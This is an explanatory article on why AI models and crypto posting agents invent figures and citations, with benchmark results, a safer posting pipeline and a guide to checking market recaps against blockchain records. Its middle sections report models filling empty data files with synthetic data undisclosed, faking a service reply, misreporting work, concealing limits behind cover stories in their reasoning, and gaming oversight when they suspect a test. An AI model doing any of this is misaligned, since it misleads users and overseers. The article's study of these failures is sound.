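*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested models on research-level mathematics. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models released in 2026 cited far more than their 2025 predecessors, and more of their citations were fake. The paper suggests that developers trained the newer models with search tools and rewarded them for citing what they found, so without internet access, as in this test, the models kept citing and made up the references. No experiment isolated this cause, and the newer models differ in many other ways. Still, more capable models in all three families produced more fakes, which hints that ignorance is not the whole problem.

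### A signal inside the model

Naboulsi also used a probe to look for traces of fabrication in the internal activity of one model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. A probe is a small program that learns to classify items using the numbers a model computes while it processes text. It scores 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the items perfectly.

A probe trained to tell true statements about science from false ones scored 0.947 on new statements of the same sort. It scored 0.434 on the model's citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. So the signal in the model that marks false statements about science doesn't identify fake references.

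A probe trained on the citations themselves did much better, scoring 0.886 on references from questions it hadn't seen. To check that it wasn't just detecting hard questions, Naboulsi ran a probe for difficulty on the same task, and that probe scored only 0.522.

This is a real internal signal, but Naboulsi rules out the conclusion that the model knows a citation is fake. The results are also consistent, Naboulsi adds, with a model that doesn't represent the difference between fake and real citations at all. The probe read the model's activity over the words of each citation, so it may have picked up only a shallow difference, such as how fake and real titles are worded. The model may also not use the signal when it writes. A planned test on a 70-billion-parameter model wasn't run because the computing budget was too small.

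### Empty files and broken tools

A false citation may only be the result of faulty recall. A missing tool or an empty file is a better test, because the model's input contains the evidence that something is wrong.

When the research lab Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the model wrote that it had run code, which it had no means of doing.

AI models were still inventing data in 2026. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave AI research agents tasks that they could not honestly complete. In three tasks the data file was empty, and every model tested filled it with synthetic data and delivered a report. A Claude model received a file with nine column headings and no rows, and didn't disclose that it had supplied the data itself. In another task, a Qwen model had no access key for an outside service. It wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message ID and usage statistics, and analysed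 the reply as if it were real.

It is hard to see how a model could compose such a reply without registering that no real one had arrived. But it may not have planned to deceive anyone. Programmers often write mock replies to test their software, and the model could have been following that practice. The final report made this a deception by leaving out the substitution.

Sethi and colleagues come closest to showing that a model had the information it needed but didn't use it. Their model seldom invented values when it had to write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before its answer. When it wrote "FAILED", the answer that followed was honest more than 99% of the time, whereas nearly half of the answers without a status line contained a fabrication. Some answers correctly began with "FAILED" but then gave a false explanation of what had gone wrong. Only one of 5,111 responses gave a value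 with a warning.

One weakness of this evidence is that the instruction listed what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. The model may therefore have recognized some failures only because the instruction described them.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found a similar drop. As they tightened the rules on what an agent could report after a tool had failed, the share of responses with fabricated details fell from 28.3% to 14.3% and then to 0.8%. The agents didn't achieve this by refusing to help, since the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

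Developers report that the models themselves are becoming more honest about their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it hadn't made. OpenAI picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

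*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 84.8% for honesty when it lacked a tool it needed. The best earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 61.8%, though it had scored 95.4% on a separate test of honesty under pressure. The two tests are too different to compare closely, but they suggest that a model can stick to what it believes under pressure and still make up the output of a tool it doesn't have. That looks more like a failure to notice that the tool is missing than a lie.

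Overconfidence could also explain some false reports. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of research on deception by language models, cites an evaluation in which every model tested overestimated its own chances of success. The overconfidence grew as the models worked through tasks with several steps. If so, a model that reports finishing work it never did may itself be mistaken.

### When the reasoning admits it

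Any stated intention would appear in a model's written reasoning, where researchers have found examples. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a 2024 case in which OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model's reasoning included the fact that it couldn't open web addresses, but it left this out of its reply to the user.

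Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and give the result, when the work was more than it could do. They report that its reasoning in response to such requests often shows intentional deception. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) includes a starker example, in which a model acknowledges that it is hiding information from the user, plans a cover story and expresses satisfaction that the deception worked.

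These are selected examples, so they show that models can state such an intention, not that they usually do. Tekofsky found no stated intention in the 16 models that had run in the AI Village, despite all the false emails.

The lack of an admission in a model's reasoning doesn't prove that the model was unaware it invented a figure, though. In another sample from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, the model conceals something while its reasoning describes this as offering "a different perspective". *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that two Qwen models invented facts in their reasoning without comment, which makes the deception hard to spot in the reasoning.

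Reasoning may also become less revealing as models improve. OpenAI tested how well models could follow instructions about the form and content of their reasoning, such as an instruction to think about something unrelated to the question. In reasoning of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Even if reasoning were reliable evidence, readers of a posting agent's account couldn't use it, because they don't see it.

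### When the model expects a check

A follow-up question can reveal that a model knew more than its first answer showed. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* gives models a list of who can contact whom, with one link in the chain missing, and asks whether the first person can reach the last. It later asks about only the missing link. If a model says the whole chain works but then correctly says the single link doesn't exist, it had the information it needed for the first answer. If it gets both wrong, it probably just lost track of the links. A researcher could test market recaps the same way, by asking a posting agent's model for a recap and then asking what data it had received.

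A change in behaviour under observation would be stronger evidence, because an honest mistake shouldn't depend on who is watching. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" to describe cases where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Its system card includes examples from Astra's reasoning, but none involve invented prices. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of sessions, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

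Awareness of being tested could make a new model look more honest than it is. OpenAI checked for this with another new model, GPT-6 Sol, which had about 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 37% after OpenAI left out every task in which GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra had shown signs of suspecting a test. At least the suspicions that the models wrote down don't explain the improvement.

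In a fourth prompt, Naboulsi told models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The share of answers containing a citation was 31.9% with this prompt, down from 67.7% with the plain question. The models could evidently leave citations out, but the drop doesn't show that they left out fake ones in particular.

The same doubt would apply to a test on market figures. A researcher could run a posting agent with no price data and tell the model, in half of the prompts, that someone will check every number against the exchange's records before publication. If the model then wrote fewer prices, it might only be avoiding numbers in general. The prompts would therefore also need to include some real prices. If the model kept the real prices in its posts and left out the invented ones, it must have had some way to tell them apart.

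## Would live data or better models stop it?

The three explanations also imply different fixes. If models invent prices because training taught them to guess, a model that guesses less should help even without live data. If the posting software is at fault, a live data feed should help even with an ordinary model. If the problem persists because of financial incentives, either fix might work, but operators have little reason to pay for one.

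A model with no data must either recall a figure or decline to give one. If the figure is in the prompt, the model only has to report it correctly. Supplying the data and requiring the text to follow it is called grounding. A model can be good at one of these two tasks and poor at the other, and a published "hallucination rate" may measure only one of them.

### Recalling a figure without data

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a useful test of recall, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as business, law and health. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer is not penalized.

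Only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 did no better than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13 points.

Scores are now far higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79% of its answers right. The questions didn't get easier, because the October 2026 version dropped questions that no longer distinguished between models. Models score almost the same on published and unpublished questions, so they probably haven't just memorised the published ones.

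We can estimate how often Fable guesses from those two results. If it answered 79% of questions correctly and its net score is 67, it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. So when Fable didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 57% of the time. Because the published scores are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and it is much lower for some models. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. Its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it presumably contains far less factual knowledge than Fable, but its hallucination rate is still much lower.

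For a recap written without data, this rate matters more than the net score, because a model's knowledge is little help with prices from after its training data ends. The training data for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ends in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its pre-release tests of the two models.

Whether newer models guess less depends on the developer. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the strong results of Anthropic's models to their low hallucination rates, while Gemini 3 Pro led mainly because it answered more questions correctly. A year later, Anthropic's models answer more questions correctly than Google's but also guess more often.

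Anthropic's own tests had similar results. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, got 60.1% of a set of hard questions right and was unsure about 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. It got the remaining 27% wrong, about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

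OpenAI tests its models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially on settings that allow little time for reasoning. That should help posting agents, which may well run on cheap, fast settings. But a model can avoid an error either by giving the right answer or by giving none, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two.

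So an operator could prevent many invented figures by choosing a model with a low guessing rate, which isn't always the newest or most knowledgeable one. But the 4% figure comes from a question-and-answer test. A request for an engaging tweet about yesterday's sales gives a model much less reason to decline, and no one seems to have measured the guessing rate for such requests.

### Writing from data the model can see

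Letting the model search the web is the easiest way to give it data. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 found incorrect information in up to 5.8% of responses with browsing and 10.9% without, as reported in *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Browsing roughly halved the errors but didn't eliminate them. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants handle news and found that they misrepresented it in 45% of cases, according to Voronoi. That figure covers many kinds of faults, so it isn't comparable with the 5.8%.

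A model that searches for live data may find the wrong page, so a cleaner test puts the correct data in the prompt and checks whether the text matches it. Researchers ran this kind of test well before chatbots. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017), Wiseman, Shieber and Rush trained models to write basketball reports from tables of scores and player statistics, using human-written reports from the sports site RotoWire as examples. They extracted the facts from each machine-written report and compared them with the table. The reports were fluent, but many of the numbers were wrong. A crude system that copied numbers into fixed sentences made almost no mistakes.

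Those models were tiny by today's standards. Vectara, a company that sells AI search and hallucination detection, has tested newer ones since 2023 by giving them articles to summarize. A detection program scores each summary between 0 and 1 for how well the article supports it, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The result is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, which doesn't show how many sentences or figures in each one were wrong.

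The best-known result from this test is in Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, which compares two Chinese models. R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, and the older V3 had 3.9%. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* examined the gap further. At those rates, an account that posted six summaries a day would publish about 310 faulty ones a year with R1 and about 85 with V3.

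Most of R1's hallucinations were additions that happened to be true. Plushcap's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much*, a summary of Vectara's analysis, reports that 71.7% were "benign" in this way. If that share holds for the whole test, only about 4% of R1's summaries contained something false or otherwise harmful. V3's 3.9% presumably includes some benign cases too, so R1 may still have been worse, but by much less than the headline numbers suggest.

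The same habit is riskier in a market recap. A model that adds the capital of France to a news summary will still be right next year, but a token's "all-time high" added from memory may already be months out of date.

Crypto publications still cite the comparison as a warning about posting agents. In May 2026, Digital Today relayed a BeInCrypto report and described R1 as DeepSeek's "latest reasoning model", although R1 was about 16 months old. Vectara has since launched a new generation of the leaderboard, and a score from early 2025 is weak evidence about the models an operator would use now.

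Newer results suggest the problem is shrinking but not solved. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier Claude models to "hallucinate inputs", which means treating material as present when it isn't. Benchmarks have also become stricter. In one test of legal work, Artificial Analysis now checks everything a model delivers against the source documents and gives no credit for a piece with even one material hallucination, so that test now discourages guessing.

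Still, reporting supplied information seems to be the easier task. A University of Hong Kong (HKU) ranking scored 2025 models separately on factual accuracy and on faithfulness to the user's input. Among the 17 highest-ranked entries, the lowest faithfulness score (76) was above the highest factual score (73). OpenAI's o3 scored 100 for faithfulness and 49 for facts. The two parts of the test may not have been equally hard, so the gap is only a rough guide. However, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that models given relevant material still frequently add unsupported information or contradict that material.

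These tests mostly involve prose, but a recap usually starts from a table of trades. The closest recent evidence is probably Kaynar and colleagues' revenue task, in which the agent added up incomplete data.

### Errors that remain

With a live feed, accounts should invent figures less often, and most of the remaining errors will be real figures reported incorrectly. The examples below are simple, and several use prices from the FET case.

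| Error | Example | What code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | A 34% gain over a week, posted as the day's gain | Store the start and end time with each figure |
| Wrong unit | 1.5 million tokens posted as $1.5 million, when at 50 cents each they are worth $750,000 | Store the unit with each figure |
| Wrong venue | The lowest price on one exchange, posted as the lowest anywhere | Store the exchange and print its name |
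| Stale feed | A price from 2024, posted as this morning's | Reject data older than a set limit |
| Bad sum | A 50% fall and then a 50% rise, posted as no change, when the price is down 25% | Calculate from the first and last price |
| False cause | A price rise credited to a joke about dating | Very little |

A wrong label on a correct number is especially easy to miss. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* gives the model's scores on two honesty tests as 89.5% and 91.8%, where higher is better. A sentence later, it describes results like these as "input hallucination rates around 90 percent", which makes good scores look terrible. A reader who only compared the numbers with Anthropic's would find nothing wrong.

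### A safer way to post

An operator can prevent most of these errors by never letting the model handle a number. Suppose an account posts a daily recap of sales from one collection of digital art. The software could work like this:

1. The operator defines the figures in advance. "Yesterday's sales" might mean all completed sales of the collection on two named marketplaces, from midnight to midnight UTC, in the cryptocurrency ether. The model has no say in this.
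2. Ordinary code fetches the sales and checks that the data is complete and recent. It compares the number of rows with the count the service reports, and the total with a second source. A 5% tolerance would have caught the error in Kaynar and colleagues' revenue task, where the agent's total was 34% too low.
3. The code calculates the number of sales, the total and the change from the day before. It saves each result with its unit, period, marketplaces and a link to the underlying records.
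4. The model receives the names of the slots and a rough description, such as "small fall", but none of the figures. It writes something like "A quieter day: COUNT works sold for TOTAL on DATE."
5. The code rejects the draft if a slot is missing or if the model has added a number of its own. That includes words such as "doubled", "million" and "record", which make numerical claims without using a digit. If the draft passes, the code fills in the slots.
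6. A second program, written separately, reads the finished post. It matches every number to a saved record and checks the unit, period and marketplace as well as the value.
7. If every check passes, the software publishes the post with a link to the records. If any check fails, it publishes nothing and alerts the operator.

An empty list of sales may mean that nobody bought anything or that the feed has failed. Before the account reports that there were no sales, the code needs some other sign that the feed is working, such as recent sales from other collections on the same marketplaces. If a check fails, the software also must not prompt the model to try again without the missing figure, because the model could then fill the gap with a vague claim such as "strong demand".

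The ElizaOS example loop lacks the last step. That step also makes the operator less dependent on training the model to abstain, because the code controls when nothing is posted. Even a model that always guesses can do little harm if the software deletes its guesses.

This design leaves the model only a few words to choose, so the posts soon sound alike. An operator might reasonably drop the model and use fixed sentences, as the crude system in the RotoWire experiment did. A looser version would give the model the figures and rely on the second program to catch mistakes. The posts would read better, but the account would depend much more on how well that program interprets ordinary prose. A simple check could pass a number that matches the data by coincidence, such as a 24% rise when the only 24 on file is a number of hours.

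The evidence for the strict version is indirect. The RotoWire result shows that copying numbers into fixed sentences is very accurate, and the tool-failure experiments show that models often miss gaps in their data. A trial on real market accounts would have to count both wrong figures and posts that the software dropped needlessly.

### What would still get through

False causes are the largest gap. A post saying "FET rose after a joke about dating" could give an accurate price and still mislead readers about why it rose. The operator could ban words such as "because" and "after", but two events placed side by side can still suggest a cause. A stricter rule would forbid any mention of outside events, but that would also remove much of what makes a recap interesting.

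The second program can't detect an error that both programs share. If the operator enters the address of a copycat token, the code will fetch real trades in the wrong asset and the checker will confirm them. The checker will also confirm the data if the source is wrong. For example, some traders sell to themselves to inflate volume beyond real demand, a practice called wash trading, and each of those sales is a genuine entry on the blockchain.

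Accurate figures can still give a false impression. Suppose the collection had four sales yesterday, at 2, 3, 5 and 30 ether. The average is 10 ether, and a post giving only that figure would pass every check, even though three of the four buyers paid 5 ether or less. The median, halfway between the two middle prices, is 4 ether. The operator has to decide beforehand which figure is fairer, and an operator who owns works from the collection has an incentive to pick the average.

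The pipeline also doesn't restrain an operator who wants to lie, since that person controls the records, the code and the off switch. A better model may not help either. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it followed operators' instructions to state things it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did. A model could easily judge a flattering price in a cheerful post to be low harm, because it can't see who will trade on it.

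### An editor before publication

A human editor can catch some errors that code misses, such as a joke reported as a market event. Blockworks, the crypto publisher whose editorial policy forbids AI-generated facts, uses AI for breaking news. Under its *AI Breaking News Policy*, software filters live data from approved sources and flags events that may be newsworthy, and a custom version of GPT-5 writes the text. Staff editors then review and fact-check all AI-generated copy, including social media posts. Blockworks discloses the use of AI and provides contact details for the editors responsible.

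This is a policy, and it doesn't include an error rate or an estimate of editing time. If a recap has five figures and an editor needs two minutes to check each one, a post would take about ten minutes. An account that posts 8 to 16 times a day, the default range for the ElizaOS plugin, would then need 80 to 160 minutes of editing a day, spread around the clock. An account that posts 200 times a day would need more than 33 hours, or over four full shifts. Review also delays publication, so a price that was right when the software fetched it may be wrong by the time an editor approves it, unless the post states when the price was fetched.

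Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes the same point about office work, where double-checking can use up the hours that AI saved, and people then start to skip it. Axios cites a March 2026 study of service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. People who know AI well can also miss its errors. Axios mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job for publishing quotes that an AI tool had made up.

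Review works better if the editor has less to check. In the pipeline above, code has already matched the numbers, so the editor could spend a few seconds on the wording of most posts and look closely only at those that name a cause, a buyer or a reason to trade. At an average of 20 seconds a post, 200 posts would take a little over an hour.

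## How to check a market recap, step by step

Anyone with a web browser and a calculator can test most market recaps. The order of the checks matters, because some claims take minutes to disprove and others may have no public record. It also helps to use four verdicts. A claim is supported if a primary record matches it, false if a record contradicts it, misleading if it matches the record but gives readers the wrong idea, and unsupported if there is no record either way.

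The post below is a constructed example, so the collection and the sales don't exist. Suppose an account writes this about a collection of digital art, under the heading "Yesterday":

"412 ETH across 96 sales, floor up 18% to 2.1 ETH, top sale #4471 for 38 ETH"

ETH is the symbol for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The floor price is the lowest asking price for any item in the collection, so a floor of 2.1 ETH doesn't mean that anybody has paid 2.1 ETH. CoinDesk warns that people can manipulate the floor price to make a collection look more popular than it is.

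### Split the post and fix the period

The line contains six claims:

1. The collection had 96 sales.
2. Those sales came to 412 ETH.
3. Item #4471 sold for 38 ETH.
4. No other item sold for more.
5. The floor is 2.1 ETH.
6. The floor rose 18%.

Each claim needs its own verdict, because an account could copy the 38 ETH sale from a marketplace and make up the rest.

The next step is to find out which period and which marketplaces the figure covers. "Yesterday" might mean midnight to midnight in UTC, midnight to midnight in the writer's time zone, or the 24 hours before the post. A sale at 9 p.m. in New York on 2 December happens at 2 a.m. on 3 December in UTC, so two honest writers can assign it to different days. The total might also cover one marketplace or all of them. If the post doesn't specify, it is fair to try two or three likely readings before calling a figure wrong, but with twenty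 readings, one would probably match by accident.

### Do the sums, but don't rely on them

Dividing 412 ETH by 96 sales gives an average of 4.29 ETH. Without the top sale, the other 95 come to 374 ETH, or 3.94 ETH each. A floor of 2.1 ETH after an 18% rise means an earlier floor of 2.1 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.78 ETH. (Taking 18% off 2.1 gives 1.72, which is a common slip.)

These figures are possible. The average is above the floor and below the top sale, as it should be. If the post had given 9 sales instead of 96, the figures would have contradicted each other, because nine sales of at most 38 ETH can't total more than 342 ETH.

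But suppose another account posts "287 ETH across 71 sales, floor up 12% to 1.9 ETH, top sale #2208 for 24 ETH" about the same collection on the same day. The average sale is 4.04 ETH and the earlier floor about 1.70 ETH, so this post passes too. At most one of the two posts can be right, but checking the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either one, or to believe that either describes real sales.

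People make the same mistake with real claims. Shah's investor guide, *Edison explains*, describes a widely shared LinkedIn post that said $2.5 trillion of AI assets would lose $500 billion in value a year by the end of the decade. The arithmetic works, since $500 billion is 20% of $2.5 trillion. But Stephen Clapham, an investment analyst, showed that the conclusion didn't follow, partly because assets bought before 2025 would already be fully written off by 2030 and land and buildings last far longer than five years.

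### Look up the most specific claim

The sale of #4471 is the best claim to check first because it involves one item and one price, and the blockchain permanently records such sales. A reader can't look up a vaguer claim, such as "collectors are back".

The name of a collection isn't enough to find the item. Anyone can create another collection with the same name and the same pictures, and it could have its own #4471. What identifies the collection is its contract address, a long code beginning with 0x that belongs to the program behind it. The lookup takes about five minutes:

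1. Go to the collection's page on OpenSea, a large NFT marketplace, through a link on the project's own website. The item page has past owners, past sales and a link to the contract, OpenSea explains.
2. Enter the contract address on Etherscan, a website that displays Ethereum's records.
3. Open the inventory tab and click on the picture of #4471.
4. Scroll to the item's activity and click on the "Age" heading, which changes the times to dates in UTC.
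5. Read the price, the seller ("From") and the buyer ("To").

Etherscan's *Exploring the NFT Page* explains the last three steps and describes each column. Other blockchains have similar sites, such as PolygonScan for Polygon.

| What the history of #4471 shows | What this establishes |
|---|---|
| A sale yesterday for 38 ETH | The sale is on record, but the other five claims are still open |
| A sale yesterday for 3.8 ETH | The price is wrong, probably because someone misplaced a decimal point |
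| A sale for 38 ETH last year | The account presented an old sale as new |
| A transfer yesterday with no price | The item changed wallets, perhaps in a private sale, so the 38 ETH is unsupported |
| Nothing yesterday | The claim is false, unless the item changed hands without leaving its wallet |
| No item with that number | The writer invented the item or meant another collection |

Even when a recap's figure matches the blockchain exactly, the buyer and seller still need checking. *The Feasibility of MBSs as Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 paper on blockchain-run organisations, examines odd peaks in the price chart of an NFT collection linked to a plot of land in Wyoming. In late 2022, one account sold an item to another for 12 ETH, and a second transaction reversed the purchase within a couple of minutes. The paper suggests that a project member may have been testing transfers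 between two wallets. A recap that reported a 12 ETH sale would have matched the blockchain, even though quite possibly nobody had bought anything.

Because there were only 96 sales, a patient reader can also check the total directly. Etherscan's *Exploring The NFT Tracker Page* explains that users can filter the site's list of NFT trades by contract address. The reader can then count the rows and add up the prices to test the first two claims, and find the highest price to test the fourth. The list covers only the marketplaces that Etherscan supports, so a slightly low count doesn't prove the post is wrong.

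The floor price, which is the lowest asking price, is harder to check. Moralis, a company that supplies blockchain data, derives sale prices from trades on the blockchain but has to take floor prices from marketplace listings, which aren't on the blockchain, so yesterday's floor may have left no public record. A reader can compare 2.1 ETH with today's floor on OpenSea, but can't confirm the 18% rise without a saved page or a chart of past floors. Etherscan's "Min Price" is no substitute, because it is the lowest price in a recent sale.

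Recent sales can help you judge a reported floor price. If several items sold yesterday afternoon for 1.2 ETH, a floor of 2.1 ETH is doubtful, though owners sometimes accept offers below the floor.

### Where other records are

Recaps also cover token prices, auctions and companies, and each kind of claim has a different primary record.

| Claim | Primary record | What the record can't show |
|---|---|---|
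| Sale of an NFT, or a token trade made on a blockchain | The transaction | Whether one person owns both wallets |
| Trading volume on an exchange | The exchange's own trade data | Trading elsewhere, or whether the trades were genuine |
| Auction sale | The auction house's published result | Whether the buyer has paid |
| Private sale | A contract, invoice or bank record | Usually anything, because outsiders can't see it |
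| Company revenue | The company's official filing | Revenue since the period ended |

A transaction may not show a price for each item. *Price Attribution*, a guide from another data company, Mnemonic, lists bundles of items from different collections among the cases where the company assigns no price. If #4471 sold together with two other works for 60 ETH, nobody can tell from the blockchain whether 38 ETH of that was for #4471.

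Most large exchanges record trades in their own books and move coins on the blockchain only when customers deposit or withdraw them, so readers can't use Etherscan to check a claim about trading volume on Binance. They have to rely on the exchange's figures or on a service that collects them.

Auction results need care because the reported price may or may not include the buyer's fee. With a 25% fee, a winning bid of $100,000 costs the buyer $125,000, so two accurate reports can give different prices for the same sale.

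Shah advises checking revenue figures against company filings and regulatory announcements. American listed companies file theirs in EDGAR, a free public database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A filing normally covers a quarter or a year, so readers can't use it to confirm what a company earned yesterday. A small private company may not publish its revenue.

Private sales are often impossible to check. If an account reports that a collector paid $2 million for a painting in a private deal, a reader would expect to find no record whether or not the deal took place. The reader can therefore call the claim unsupported, but not false. The lack of support is still a good reason not to repeat the price.

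### Compare totals across two services

A total is harder to check than a single sale because somebody has to decide what to count. Several free services for checking market figures were still available in late 2026. CoinGecko's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance FET Price* had current figures for the FET token on 1 December. CryptoSlam, which tracks NFT sales, issued a weekly tally on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *NFT Sales Rise to $35.11 Million as Transactions Decline* (2026). OpenSea and Etherscan have their own sales statistics. Dune keeps public tables of NFT trades read from each marketplace's contracts, though using them directly takes some database skill.

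DappRadar, once a popular source, announced in November 2025 that it was closing after seven years (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Crypto tracking platform DappRadar shuts down, citing financial woes*). A recap that cites DappRadar for yesterday's volume is therefore suspect.

Honest services can give very different totals because they count different sales. OpenSea counts resales as well as first sales of new items through its SeaDrop tool. If a collection had 300 ETH of first sales through SeaDrop and 112 ETH of resales, OpenSea would show 412 ETH, while a service that counted only resales would show 112 ETH.

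CoinGecko listed $66.0 million of FET trading in 24 hours. It put trading in perpetual futures, which are bets on the price with no expiry date, at 4.1 times the volume of the token itself, so a writer who included futures would report a much larger number. The same page also showed two volumes for the most active trading pair, $8.71 million and $8.75 million, presumably because they updated at different times.

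The counts can differ widely on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in the answer to a question. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. In *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted*, Slivkoff (2025) examined a trade in which someone sold 10,000 "yes" shares for $90. One buyer took 3,157 of them for $28.41. Polymarket matched the rest with "no" shares from a second seller, redeemed each pair for $1 and split the money between the two sellers, with $6,781.39 going to the second. The trade therefore came to $90 on the first seller's side and about $6,810 on the other.

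Polymarket's software records both sides of each trade. Each record is accurate, but a service that adds them up counts every trade twice, so a simple sale for $4.13 becomes $8.26 of volume. Over a month, the two sides have roughly equal totals, and their sum is about twice as large as either one.

Slivkoff discloses that he works for Paradigm, which has invested in Polymarket's rival Kalshi. An account that publishes Polymarket's data rejected the accusation, according to *Polymarket Team Member Accuses Kalshi of Inflating Esports Trading Volume*. The account said the main dashboards covering both companies count only one side of each trade for both. Slivkoff also accepts one-sided counts, so the dispute is partly about how each dashboard counted trades. He reports that DefiLlama, Allium, Blockworks and others were correcting their dashboards after he raised the problem, which supports his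 main point.

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) removes about 50–55% of all records by excluding those that involve two addresses, which appear to be the exchange contracts Slivkoff identified. This fits his account but isn't fully independent confirmation, because the paper draws on his work.

A reader can use the percentage changes in a recap to work out the previous week's figures, then compare them with the previous recap. The CryptoSlam tally of 17 November had 86,041 buyers, up 174.91%, which implies about 31,300 the week before. But EconoTimes' *Ethereum Leads $34.95 Million Weekly NFT Sales Snapshot for Nov. 10* (2026) reported only 20,610. The later recap also implies about 657,000 transactions for the earlier week, while the earlier one reported 699,319. The two may have used different sources or slightly different weeks, or someone may have revised the data. The mismatch doesn't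 prove that any figure is invented, but it is a reason not to repeat "buyers nearly tripled" without an explanation.

Small gaps between a reported total and the sum of its parts usually come from rounding. EconoTimes' *Bullish Reports $53.1 Billion in November Trading Volume* (2026) points out that a crypto exchange's three categories of trading, $50.1 billion, $2.6 billion and $300 million, add up to $53.0 billion, not the reported $53.1 billion. If the first two were $50.14 billion and $2.64 billion before rounding, the total would be $53.08 billion, and every published figure would be correctly rounded.

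In the constructed example, suppose one service shows 412 ETH for the day and another shows 374. The difference is exactly the price of #4471, so the second service probably excluded that sale as a wash trade. A total of 206 or 824 ETH would suggest someone had counted both sides of each trade.

### When a recorded sale is misleading

If someone sells #4471 ten times between two of their own wallets at 38 ETH each time, they add 380 ETH to the collection's volume and still own the NFT. A recap can report the collection's volume accurately and still include wash trades like these.

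Wash trading happened on a large scale in 2023. On 14 February, Blur, an NFT marketplace, began giving its own tokens to users and letting them collect points towards more. It charged no marketplace fee, so selling to oneself cost little beyond the blockchain's transaction fees. According to Forkast's *At least US$577 million of Blur-linked NFT sales are wash trades*, CryptoSlam soon flagged at least $577 million of wash trades, after its engineers noticed items reselling quickly at almost the same price. Blur overtook OpenSea in sales volume, and worldwide NFT sales appeared to reach their highest level since January 2022.

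CryptoSlam then removed the suspect trades from its past totals, as it had done in 2022 with $8 billion of trades linked to another marketplace, LooksRare. So a recap from early that week could have copied CryptoSlam's total correctly and still differ from the total on CryptoSlam's site today.

Days before the giveaway, Alsie L. had argued in *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum part 2* (2023), a post on Dune's blog, that about 90% of Blur's volume was genuine. A filter flagged 11% of Blur's volume, compared with 98% on LooksRare and 85% on X2Y2, two marketplaces that paid users based on how much they traded. Blur's hourly volume also looked steady, while the other two had sudden spikes between quiet hours.

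This conflicts with CryptoSlam's findings less than it seems to, because the article came out on 10 February and the flagged trades began on the 14th. An estimate of wash trading can go out of date as soon as the rewards change. CryptoSlam classed more than $635 million of April's NFT sales on Ethereum as wash trades, nearly 60% of the total, according to Forkast's *Ethereum had over US$635 mln in NFT wash trades in April*.

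Alsie L.'s figures are also a reason to look for wash trades among the largest sales. The flagged trades made up 11% of Blur's volume but only 1.56% of its trades, so on average they were nearly eight times as large as the others. In the constructed post, the top sale is almost ten times the average of the rest, so it is the first to examine. It isn't necessarily a wash trade, since some works really are worth more.

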